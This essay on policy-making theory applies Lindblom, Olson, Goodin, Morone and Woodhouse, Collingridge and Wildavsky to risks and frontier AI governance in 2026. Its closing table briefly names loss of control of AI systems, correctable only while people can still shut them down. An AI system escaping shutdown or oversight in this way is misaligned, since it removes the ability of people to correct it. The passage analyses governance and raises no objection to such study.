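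The evidence therefore supports some advantage for the affluent, but not the claim that everyone else is powerless. It bears less on Lindblom's thesis. Morris notes that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn enough to put their household in the top tenth by income, and nobody fears that they will stop investing. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups in the study, but Bashir points out that this was because Gilens and Page counted more business groups, and that the difference roughly disappeared after they adjusted for the number of groups. The study also began with proposals that pollsters chose to ask about, so it could not detect grand issues that nobody raised.

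### AI companies in 2026

AI companies make some decisions with very large public consequences, such as when to release a new model, but it is less clear whether governments depend on them in the way Lindblom described. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. In a $30 trillion economy, 0.3 per cent is $90 billion. A government would notice that loss, but it is much smaller than the fall of about 4 per cent in American GDP during the recession that began in 2007. Most of the spending on data centres goes on imports, so other countries would bear part of the loss. A crash in share prices could do more damage than these figures suggest.

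AI companies have less influence over officials through jobs than Tesla had. A finished data centre employs far fewer people than a car factory, and many voters worry that AI will destroy jobs if it succeeds. Fear of unemployment could therefore push officials towards regulation. Governments may depend on AI companies more for military and intelligence purposes than for jobs, which would give the companies a similar advantage, but Lindblom's four steps do not cover this kind of dependence.

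The companies also propose laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to require government testing of the most capable models before public release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the tests and recommend precautions, but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, a developer could release its model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

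This fits Lindblom's account in one important respect, because the proposal leaves the company its corporate prerogative to decide when to release a product. But OpenAI also asks for yearly independent audits, compulsory reports of serious incidents and penalties for breaking the rules, which a company that could dictate policy would have little reason to offer. It even says that the pace of AI innovation is a matter for democratic decision. That is close to a grand issue, and companies and politicians are discussing it openly, which Lindblom would not have expected. However, a proposal shows only what a company will accept in public, and Congress may demand more or less.

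California offers a better test, because it has so many AI companies to lose. In 2024 its governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill after companies warned that it would drive developers away. The governor noted in the veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, although the stated objection was that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later the governor signed a milder law. The legislature could regulate the industry, but only mildly, which is roughly what Lindblom's theory predicts.

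AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that month's midterms and that AI safety groups did well. It thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so these results are weak evidence of what the public wants from AI policy.

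They do count against the idea that AI companies can buy elections, but they are weak evidence about the privileged position, which is supposed to work on whoever wins. Transformer expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely in the new Congress, although President Trump would still have to sign it. If legislators who owe the industry nothing weaken their bills after companies warn of lost investment, Lindblom's explanation will look better than one based on campaign money. If they pass strict rules despite such warnings, AI companies are less privileged than the theory implies.

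## Whose interests does the bargaining leave out?

Companies can make officials listen because they can invest somewhere else. Most people can't apply that kind of pressure, and some people affected by a policy take no part in the bargaining. Lindblom relied on nearly every important value having a watchdog, but a watchdog can be missing for different reasons. Consumers and taxpayers often lack one because each of them has too little at stake to pay for it. Future people lack the means to vote, bargain or threaten anyone. Foreigners have those means in their own countries, but they usually have no standing in the country whose decisions affect them.

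### Large groups with small stakes

The pluralist David Truman expected people with a common interest to organise once somebody seriously threatened it. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, replied that they might not, even if they all knew what they would gain, because each can enjoy the result without helping to achieve it.

Suppose a sugar tariff earns ten producers $10 million each and costs 50 million households $3 each. The producers gain $100 million and the households lose $150 million. Either side can run a $1 million campaign that shifts the tariff's chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

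| | Expected benefit of a $1 million campaign |
|---|---|
| One producer | $2 million |
| One household | $0.60 |
| All households together | $30 million |

One producer would profit from paying for a whole campaign, even if the other nine gave nothing. The households would together gain 30 times what their campaign cost, but a household that gives $1 pays for only a millionth of it and can expect far less than a cent in return.

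Some large groups get round this with selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. In the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson gives the example of American farm organisations, which collect dues through associated cooperatives and insurance companies. Doctors' associations offer members journals and insurance. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and cannot make membership a condition of getting a job, so organised bargaining tends to favour people who are already well placed.

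Truman answered that politicians look after unorganised groups for fear that the groups will organise. Olson thought this was hard to test. If a group stays quiet after losing, a pluralist can always say the loss wasn't serious.

However, Olson's argument is too pessimistic about large groups. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that they have more resources and more people who might contribute. In the example, 10,000 enthusiasts, or one household in 5,000, could pay for the households' campaign by giving $100 each. Activists also won clean air and clean water laws that benefited very large groups. Olson's theory is better at explaining why hardly anybody campaigns against a sugar tariff than why people campaign for clean air, which many of them care about for more than selfish reasons.

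### People who do not exist yet

Enthusiasts can campaign for future people too, but only present voters can reward a politician who listens. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 to test whether voters reward even a few years' foresight.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, and on average $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, brought the party no detectable gain. The federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, but 5 cents before the 2004 election.

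Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Spending 1 per cent more on it reduced damage in the next election cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37. They put the total at about $15 per dollar after adding savings in later cycles and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out.

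Given the estimate's standard error, the savings in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project may be worth less if the government has already paid for the most urgent ones. Even the low figure would make preparedness a good investment.

It is less certain that voters are to blame. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Telling a pollster this is easy, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters hear about relief on the news but seldom about preparedness, and that officials wrongly assume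 the public doesn't care about preparedness. Both sets of findings can be true, because people can't reward spending they haven't heard of.

Most of the people who benefit from a flood wall within four years are current voters, so these studies offer little direct evidence about anyone born a century from now. But if politicians gain nothing by protecting their own voters from the next flood, they have even less reason to protect people who will never vote for them.

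In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people several generations away at all. The usual argument for such a view is that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so nobody in the distant future can complain that they would have been better off under another policy. But whoever lives beside a waste dump in 2300 will have an interest in clean water, and people today can decide whether the dump leaks.

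### People on the other side of a border

The philosopher Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Most countries give the vote mainly to citizens who live within their borders. In a chapter of a book edited by Fung and Gray (2024), Goodin argues that living near one another was only ever a rough sign of how often and how deeply people affect one another. It has become a less reliable one now that wars and farm surpluses do so much harm at a distance.

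The principle is hard to apply because who should have a vote can depend on the result, which nobody knows until the vote is over. Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river that flows into its neighbour. The neighbour's farmers should have had a vote if the country builds the dam, because they lose water, but they had no claim to one if it doesn't, because the decision leaves them as they were.

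Goodin's solution was to include "all interests possibly affected by any possible decision under any possible agenda" (quoted in Angell 2019). Because a government can put almost anything on its agenda, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepts this as the ideal but grants that it may be politically impossible.

He also argues that extra voters do no harm, because people with no interest in a decision will vote at random and cancel one another out. This is true only if their votes are random. Suppose a million affected people support a proposal by 600,000 to 400,000, and 5 billion unaffected people vote too. Random votes would overturn the result less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the 5 billion vote against the proposal by 50.01 to 49.99 per cent, their majority of a million outweighs the affected people's majority of 200,000.

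Giving more votes to people with more at stake would help. Angell and Huseby discuss this option and another, in which everybody has the same total voting power and chooses how to divide it among decisions. Weighting votes by stake requires somebody to measure the stakes, and whoever does so could determine the result in advance.

Goodin also suggests more modest steps, such as letting foreigners vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. In *Global democracy* (2010), he points out that countries limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable long before they gave everyone a vote. International reform could follow the same order.

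### Would a central authority do better?

Lindblom accepted that bargaining represents people unequally, but replied that a central authority may represent them no better. The strength of this reply depends on who is left out of the bargaining.

Bargaining works least well for large groups whose members each have little at stake. In 1930 members of Congress traded votes to raise tariffs on one another's local products. From 1934 Congress let the president negotiate reductions with other countries, and American tariffs fell a long way over the next two decades. A president answers to voters across the country, and so has more reason than a member from a sugar district to consider the $3 that each household loses. Tariffs also fell because inflation eroded duties fixed in dollars and because well-organised exporters lobbied for the agreements.

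Lindblom's reply is much stronger for future people. Presidents controlled much of the disaster spending that Healy and Malhotra studied, yet they still neglected preparedness. They didn't even treat present citizens equally. A county received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party. Planners who face no elections can do worse. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton. The sea eventually lost most of its water, and its fishing industry collapsed.

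A central government that answers only to its own citizens also has little reason to serve foreigners better than bargaining does. These points count against replacing bargaining with planning, but they don't justify leaving the bargaining as it is, because a government can appoint someone to represent the people who are left out.

### Commissioners, courts and campaigners

Parents can speak for their young children, but this guardianship weakens with each generation. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive today will have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin's figure of 256 is too low.) Each of those descendants will have about as many ancestors in today's generation, so no single ancestor is likely to feel responsible for them. Goodin therefore prefers laws that set out duties to the future, with a commissioner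 who can complain when the government breaks them.

Hungary's parliament created such a post in 2007, and the first commissioner, an environmental lawyer, took office the next year. A new government with a two-thirds majority then rewrote the constitution, and in 2012 the commissioner became a deputy in a general human rights office. Goodin would call this demotion undemocratic, because he thinks a majority has no right to silence people its decisions affect.

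Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. The commissioner reviews what public bodies do and makes recommendations, but cannot veto their decisions. Public bodies must follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference the commissioner made.

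Courts can force a government to act if the law gives them grounds and a living person can bring the case. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, which threatened the future freedom of the young people who had sued. Parliament soon tightened the targets. The court rejected the claims of people in Bangladesh and Nepal who had joined the challenge. The case therefore helped people who will be alive in 2040 and have rights under German law, but it did much less for people abroad.

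Foreigners have sometimes done better when campaigners took up their interests. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines helped bring about a 1997 treaty that most countries have joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. Many of the people the treaty protects live in poor countries with little influence. But campaigners choose their own causes, and the people they claim to represent cannot vote them out.

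International law offers compensation, which Goodin proposed as a fallback in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). In the best-known case, arbitrators made Canada pay for damage that smoke from a smelter in British Columbia had done to farms in Washington State. Both governments had agreed to the arbitration, and the farmers had a powerful government behind them. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it cannot help people who have died.

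### Who is missing from AI governance

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, so most of the world's people live outside the countries where decisions about it are made. Their governments could object on their behalf, but Chatham House, a research institute in London, observes that developing countries largely depend on American or Chinese technology and that many put access to it ahead of regulating it. These governments may be representing their citizens faithfully, since people who lack good doctors and teachers have a strong interest in cheap AI. Still, a government asking for access is in a poor position to complain about risks.

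The United Nations gives these countries a way to be heard. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The panel reports on evidence but does not prescribe policy, and neither body covers military uses.

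This is close to Goodin's modest first step, because a government without AI experts of its own can use the panel's findings to question a company's assurances. The panel still gives such a government far less than a vote. Chatham House notes that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology, and that its habit of seeking consensus can reduce agreements to whatever the most reluctant member will accept. Rivalry between the United States and China makes that member harder to persuade.

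AI also affects many large groups whose members each have a small stake. According to Chatham House, the digital industry was spending $175 million a year on lobbying in Brussels by 2025. The European Union's 450 million residents could match that for about 39 cents each, but Olson's logic explains why they don't. Groups that favour stronger safeguards have raised money from other sources, including Anthropic. Olson expected something like this, because a member with an unusually large stake may find it worthwhile to pay for what everyone else gets free. But the public then relies on watchdogs funded partly by a company they should be watching.

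The people exposed to AI harms that have not yet happened include many current voters as well as future generations. They are in much the same position as people living behind a weak flood wall. Chatham House thinks a durable system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, which would repeat the pattern of neglecting preparedness and paying for relief. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues give some reason to hope that voters would support prevention if they heard about it, but those surveys asked about weather and disease rather than AI. Nobody can yet calculate an AI equivalent of the $7.37 figure, because that figure came from a long record of past disasters.

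## How can societies learn from error when an error could be a catastrophe?

Some dangers might do so much harm the first time that societies cannot wait for a disaster to learn from. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked how the United States had used nuclear power, pesticides and other risky technologies for decades without a catastrophe. Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale, and they dedicated the book partly to him.

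They expected to find that the government had bungled. Instead, they concluded that regulators had found sensible ways to make trial and error less dangerous, although few regulators thought of these as a system.

### When ordinary trial and error works

Ordinary trial and error works only when people can bear the consequences of errors and get feedback fairly promptly, in a form they can understand. A city that raises its parking charges meets both conditions. If shops lose customers, the owners complain within weeks and the council can lower the charges again.

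The two conditions give a grid with the axis for harm that Braybrooke and Lindblom's grid lacked.

| | Errors are bearable | Errors could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is prompt and clear | Most budgets and ordinary economic policy. Method: ordinary trial and error | Laboratory work on dangerous microbes. Method: protect against the worst, then use trial and error |
| Feedback is late or unclear | Policing and other social programmes. Method: try several approaches at once, or run controlled pilots | Sudden crises. Method: practise on simulations |

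The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows why someone might try several approaches at once. Its managers did not know which way of enriching uranium would work, and they thought they had no time to try them one at a time. So they pursued several together and adjusted as results came in.

For crises, Morone and Woodhouse pointed to pilots and air traffic controllers, who learn from mistakes they make in simulators. This is the least satisfying answer in the grid, because a simulation prepares people only for emergencies like those its designers imagined.

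Morone and Woodhouse advised that if an error would do too much harm, officials should first find a way to limit the harm, so that trial and error can work. Many experts instead give up on trial and error when a problem is dangerous and try to analyse everything in advance.

### Five strategies

Morone and Woodhouse found five strategies in use, though no regulator used all of them well:

- *Protect against the worst.* A government can ban a technology, limit its use, stop errors from turning into accidents, contain the accidents, or reduce the harm afterwards. The engineers who designed the first nuclear submarines could not contain an accident or move the crew away from it. They relied on backup systems, and on parts that could withstand far more heat and pressure than they expected.
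- *Err on the side of caution.* Regulators can plan for the worst plausible case. They can also make a manufacturer show that a product is safe, so that the government does not have to prove it dangerous.
- *Test.* In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They let water boil in small experimental reactors, which stayed under control, and the industry began to design full-sized reactors that worked this way.
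- *Learn from experience.* Officials look for mishaps that happen despite the precautions, and change the rules to prevent them from happening again.
- *Set priorities.* American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals. By 1986 a federal committee had considered nearly 4,000 of them, reviewed about 500 in detail and picked out just over 100 chemicals or groups of chemicals for testing.

Ideally, officials start with strict precautions, use tests and experience to find out how bad the danger is, and then tighten or relax the precautions.

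The strategies leave open how much caution is enough. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, however weakly. Chemists later learned to detect chemicals at a few parts per billion and found traces of suspect ones in almost every food. Regulators have rarely applied the ban.

Caution also uses money that could save more lives elsewhere. Morone and Woodhouse reproduced estimates that highway safety programmes cost $140,000 and one proposed device for reactors $3 billion per life saved. At those rates, the money needed to save one life with the device could save about 21,000 on the roads. They thought regulators should deal with the worst neglected risks before making fine adjustments to those already under control.

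### Recombinant DNA

The case closest to the ideal sequence began in 1971, when the biochemist Paul Berg proposed inserting DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. Combining DNA from different organisms is called recombinant DNA research. Colleagues feared that a laboratory worker might swallow the altered bacteria and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

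In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the experiments that looked most dangerous, and they did. An international conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines the following February. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these into detailed rules in June 1976.

The NIH prohibited six kinds of experiment, including growing more than ten litres of altered organisms and deliberately releasing them outdoors. For all other experiments, the NIH required stricter containment as the possible hazard increased. The most hazardous experiments it allowed required air locks, shower rooms and equipment to decontaminate the air. Researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that they would do little harm if they escaped.

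Scientists then tested the fears one at a time. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the standard laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within days. Over two years, other researchers monitored 64 people who worked with the strain and never found it in their stools.

In a worst-case test, researchers tried to make the bacteria dangerous by adding a virus's DNA, then gave them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus itself. The results were not completely reassuring, because bacteria of this species can settle in people taking antibiotics, and critics pointed out that the one harmful combination had opened a new route of infection.

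The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, and by then it no longer prohibited any category of experiment. In 1977, members of Congress had proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, but neither chamber voted on any of them.

This was an easy case because researchers could contain the hazard and test it in a laboratory. The danger may also have been close to zero from the start, in which case almost any rules would have looked successful. The precautions were still valuable, because nobody knew in 1976 how great the danger was, and the precautions let scientists find out without risking an epidemic.

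Critics suspected that scientists played down their doubts once they feared regulation by outsiders, and noted that the NIH was funding the work it regulated. Morone and Woodhouse replied that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest, yet experts kept arguing about reactors. This comparison makes it less likely that self-interest alone produced the scientists' agreement, but it doesn't show that the NIH relaxed the rules at the right speed.

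### Pesticides and reactors

Farmers began using chemical pesticides with hardly any protection in place. The first feedback was good, because they had larger crops to sell. Some bad feedback also came quickly. Soon after the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that sprays were killing their bees, which concerned fruit growers who needed the bees for pollination. By the 1890s, experts were advising growers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming before spraying.

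DDT was much harder to learn about, because it harmed wildlife gradually and far from the farms. Persuasive evidence took some 25 years to accumulate, and meanwhile the chemical built up in birds, fish and people. Some insects became resistant long before regulators acted. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant by 1946, two years after DDT was introduced there.

Farmers eventually moved to pesticides that break down sooner. In 1970 residues of DDT and similar chemicals in American food came uncomfortably close to the accepted limit. By the 1980s people were consuming less than 1 per cent of the limit for malathion, a common replacement. Trial and error had worked better than Morone and Woodhouse expected, but only after substantial harm, some of it perhaps irreversible. Pesticides also contained only about 600 chemicals, so they were easier to monitor than the other 59,000 or so chemicals.

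Nuclear regulators began with protection. From the late 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission kept reactors far from towns or enclosed them in nearly gas-tight buildings. By the late 1950s, it required those buildings to withstand the worst accident it considered credible.

The largest reactors in operation in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but in 1966 American electricity companies ordered 21 that were about six times as powerful. If the cooling failed in one of these, the fuel might melt through the floor of the building, so the commission could no longer guarantee containment. In 1967 it decided to rely mainly on preventing such accidents.

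This made its work much harder. When regulators could rely on containment, they could concentrate on whether the building would withstand the worst outcome. Now they also had to foresee every combination of failures that might melt the fuel, and someone could always think of another. The commission estimated in 1974 that reactors due to open in the early 1980s would take 8.5 hours of labour per kilowatt to build, compared with 3.5 for those of the early 1970s, partly because of extra safety features.

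In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments wrongly showed that it had closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to realise their mistake, and by then part of the core was badly damaged. Regulators had not foreseen this sequence, although a similar fault had occurred at another plant several years before. The report of it had got lost among the thousands they received.

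The containment building trapped most of the radioactive material. People living within fifty miles received an average radiation dose from the accident of less than 1 per cent of what they normally get from natural sources in a year. The measures meant to prevent an accident had failed, but containment, the older safeguard, worked even though nobody could guarantee any longer that it would.

The commission might have avoided its problem by keeping reactors small enough to contain, much as the NIH limited cultures to ten litres, though electricity would probably have cost more, at least at first. Instead, it let reactors grow so quickly that the possible harm from an error increased before the commission had learned how to limit it.

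### Analysis in support of strategy

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to decide by calculation when a reactor was safe enough. In 1982 it proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so for 200 people living within a mile the limit was

200 × 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0001 deaths a year.

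A hundred reactors that exactly met this standard would together cause about one such death a century, so nobody could check it by waiting.

The alternative was fault tree analysis, in which engineers list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, estimate the chance of each and add up the chances. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million uses. But if a flood disables both once in 10,000 uses, the true chance of losing both is about 100 times the calculated one.

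An engineer who notices that one flood could disable both pumps can move one to higher ground, which would do more good than adding a third beside them. Morone and Woodhouse thought analysis was most useful for finding weak points like this. It could not certify that a reactor was safe enough, because nobody could be sure the list of possible failures was complete. They concluded that analysis should support a strategy, not replace it. The tests on recombinant DNA supported regulators' strategy well, since each answered a question they needed to settle before changing a rule.

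The distinction is less clear for priorities. Someone who would rather spend money on highway safety than on another reactor safety device relies heavily on estimates of lives saved per dollar. But an official who acts on such an estimate and watches the results can still correct it, whereas one who removes a safeguard because it was calculated to be unnecessary may learn of the mistake from an accident.

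### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that recent writers often cite this dilemma but give much less attention to his proposals for dealing with it.

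Vinyl chloride shows the second half of the dilemma. By the time American legislators knew that the chemical caused cancer, the industry that used it was linked to 1 per cent of national product, according to a Senate committee. Regulators could have acted much more cheaply before manufacturers had built factories and trained workers around it.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly, suffer little from it in the meantime and fix it at low cost. He also wanted governments to keep several options open and to avoid technologies that combine large units, long construction times, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure.

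Suppose a country can build one large power station for £10 billion over ten years, or ten small ones for £1.2 billion each, completing one a year. The small ones cost £2 billion more in total, but the extra money lets the country change its plans partway through. If it discovers after three years that it needs much less electricity than it forecast, it can stop with three working stations. With the large project, it would have spent about £3 billion by then and would have no electricity from it.

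A wrong forecast may also be hard to notice. Collingridge described how planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the planners believe their forecast was right.

Collingridge drew on Popper and Lindblom. He wanted technologies to develop through bargaining among groups that share power and can each veto a proposal. Such bargaining could expose mistakes that experts who favour a technology would rather ignore. Genus and Stirling object that he did not say who should count as affected, or how weaker groups would get real influence. If the owners of a dangerous technology hold a veto, they can also use it to protect that technology.

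*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience and finds it real but less disabling than it sounds. A new technology can pose familiar dangers. If a new kind of factory burns coal, for example, regulators already know what the smoke will do. They have also managed well where a few competent organisations run all the dangerous equipment, as in civil aviation, and where the danger comes from research rather than from a product in wide use. They have had more trouble with unfamiliar kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and broad capabilities that are hard to define.

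### Wildavsky's case against trial without error

Aaron Wildavsky, who had studied budgets with Davis and Dempster, thought that too much caution could be dangerous. He had encouraged Morone and Woodhouse when their project was in difficulty, but in *Searching for Safety* (1988) he put much more weight than they did on the harm that precautions can do. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, summarises his argument sympathetically.

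Wildavsky held that people learn what is safe through trial and error. A regulator who forbids every trial until someone proves it harmless is asking for "trial without error", and so gives up the safer products that trials would have revealed. Risky activities can also make people safer. Joggers sometimes die of heart attacks while running, but jogging lowers their overall risk of dying of heart disease. Wildavsky also thought that most serious dangers come as surprises, so he preferred resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens, to spending heavily on preventing particular disasters. Wealth helps societies recover, and this gave him another reason to worry about rules that slow economic growth.

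The regulation of new chemicals provides some support for this argument. Since 1976 American manufacturers have had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before producing a new chemical. In 1980 the agency delayed six new plasticisers, which make plastics more flexible, and asked for more data. The manufacturer dropped them. The plasticisers already on sale had never been reviewed this way. Some industry toxicologists doubted that the new ones were more dangerous, and if they were in fact safer, the delay did harm.

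The choice between coal and nuclear power could matter far more. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says the 1986 Chernobyl accident killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and about 4,000 later through cancer. It also cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010. By these figures, three such accidents a year would have killed fewer people than American coal did. The comparison leaves out the land people had to abandon, but it shows how avoiding a frightening risk can leave a larger one in place.

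Wildavsky's argument is strongest when the worst outcome is limited. Suppose an old pesticide kills 100 farm workers a year. A new one would probably kill 20, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it would kill 300. A year's trial would cause 34 deaths on average (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 300), and farmers could go back to the old pesticide if the new one turned out worse. A regulator who insists on proof of safety first accepts, on average, 66 more deaths a year.

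Now suppose the new pesticide also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying a staple crop and starving a million people. That adds 100 expected deaths a year, so the new pesticide is now worse on average. Experience would not reveal the danger in time either, because there would be a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without a famine. Resilience would help if the country had large stores of grain, but somebody would have had to anticipate a famine and build them.

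Woodhouse later worked with Collingridge on what they called intelligent trial and error, an approach between a ban and an unprotected trial. It means taking precautions first, so that people can survive errors and notice them early. In the example, scientists would test the pesticide on staple crops in sealed greenhouses, then let farmers on one island use it while the old factory stayed open. The trial would still save some lives, and it would risk one island's harvest instead of the whole country's.

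### Was the good record luck?

Morone and Woodhouse admitted that luck explained part of the American record. A country with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would have a 36 per cent chance of avoiding one for twenty years. Twenty years without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a country's regulators are competent. Three Mile Island is better evidence, because the accident tested the safeguards and the containment held.

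The ozone layer soon provided another test. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used fluorocarbons, because of a theory that these chemicals would destroy ozone. Official forecasts of the eventual loss then fell from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1983. But in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals, and the layer has since begun to recover. The partial ban gave governments some time, but the warning came from a small team that happened to have measured ozone at one Antarctic station since the 1950s.

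The choice of cases also made the record look better. Morone and Woodhouse examined five civilian technologies in one country and left out military technology, where they thought the potential for catastrophe was almost surely greater. A January 1987 review in the Christian Science Monitor, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, called their book useful but fairly limited in scope and depth.

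Even within the United States, the claim that there had been no catastrophe depends on what counts as one. Morone and Woodhouse were concerned with threats that might kill thousands of people a year. They cited estimates that chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer in 1985, so that share would be 18,000 to 46,000 deaths. Much of the toll came from older hazards such as asbestos and mining rather than the new synthetic chemicals that worried the public. Still, regulators failed for decades to control asbestos, which was also an industrial product, and its victims died one at a time in many different places.

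Backup systems offer little protection when the same management neglects all of them. In December 1984 a pesticide chemical leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing at least 2,000 people and injuring nearly 200,000. The plant had several safeguards, but managers had turned off the cooling unit, apparently to save money, and the equipment for burning off escaping gas was out of service. The pumps for the water spray were too small, the spare tank was full, and the leaking tank held more than company rules allowed.

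Morone and Woodhouse treated Bhopal as a sign that the American system had overlooked the dangers of American companies' overseas plants. Bhopal also weakens their claim of success. If a company can run a hazardous process abroad under looser supervision, its home country's safety record may be good partly because the accidents happen elsewhere.

Their book came out in 1986, too early to cover the Chernobyl accident that April. The Soviet reactor had a dangerous design and lacked the kind of containment building that held at Three Mile Island. It exploded during a safety test for which operators had disabled some protective systems. The contrast fits the view that precautions, and not luck alone, explain why the American accident did so little harm, although the two plants differed in many other ways. A 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had exposed part of the design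 flaw, but the Soviet authorities did not tell operators at other plants.

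## Can frontier AI be governed by trial and error?

Trial and error works much better for some potential harms from frontier AI than for others. A company usually notices a break-in to its computers and survives it, but a contagious virus made with a model's help could kill millions of people before anyone traced its origin. The table therefore places three kinds of harm separately on Braybrooke and Lindblom's grid of decisions and on Morone and Woodhouse's grid of dangers.

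| | Software flaws | Misuse in biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are errors bearable? | Usually | Not if the disease spreads | Small ones have been, but the worst would not be |
| Is feedback prompt and clear? | Fairly | From tests, but not from attacks | Often late, and sometimes misleading |
| Can people correct errors in time? | Usually, within days or weeks | Yes if the company hosts the model, no if anyone can download it | Only while they can still shut the system down |
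| A typical decision, on the first grid | Who gets a new model first: small and fairly well understood | What a model should refuse to explain: small and poorly understood | How much AI research to hand over to AI: large and poorly understood |
| Method, on the second grid | Ordinary trial and error | Protect against the worst, then use trial and error | Practise on simulations |

### Software flaws

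Software makers can often write a fix within days of learning about a flaw, although users may take much longer to install it. Thefts and ransom demands also get noticed quickly. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in the weekly newsletter *AI #192* that friendly testers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, so there had been no major damage, but expected this to change. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that hackers had taken billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Whether or not AI played a part, this huge loss did not take years to discover.

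Anthropic had already treated its own model as a danger of this kind. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. The model had reportedly found thousands of software flaws that the makers did not know about. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Restricting access first and widening it later resembles the gradual loosening of the rules on recombinant DNA.

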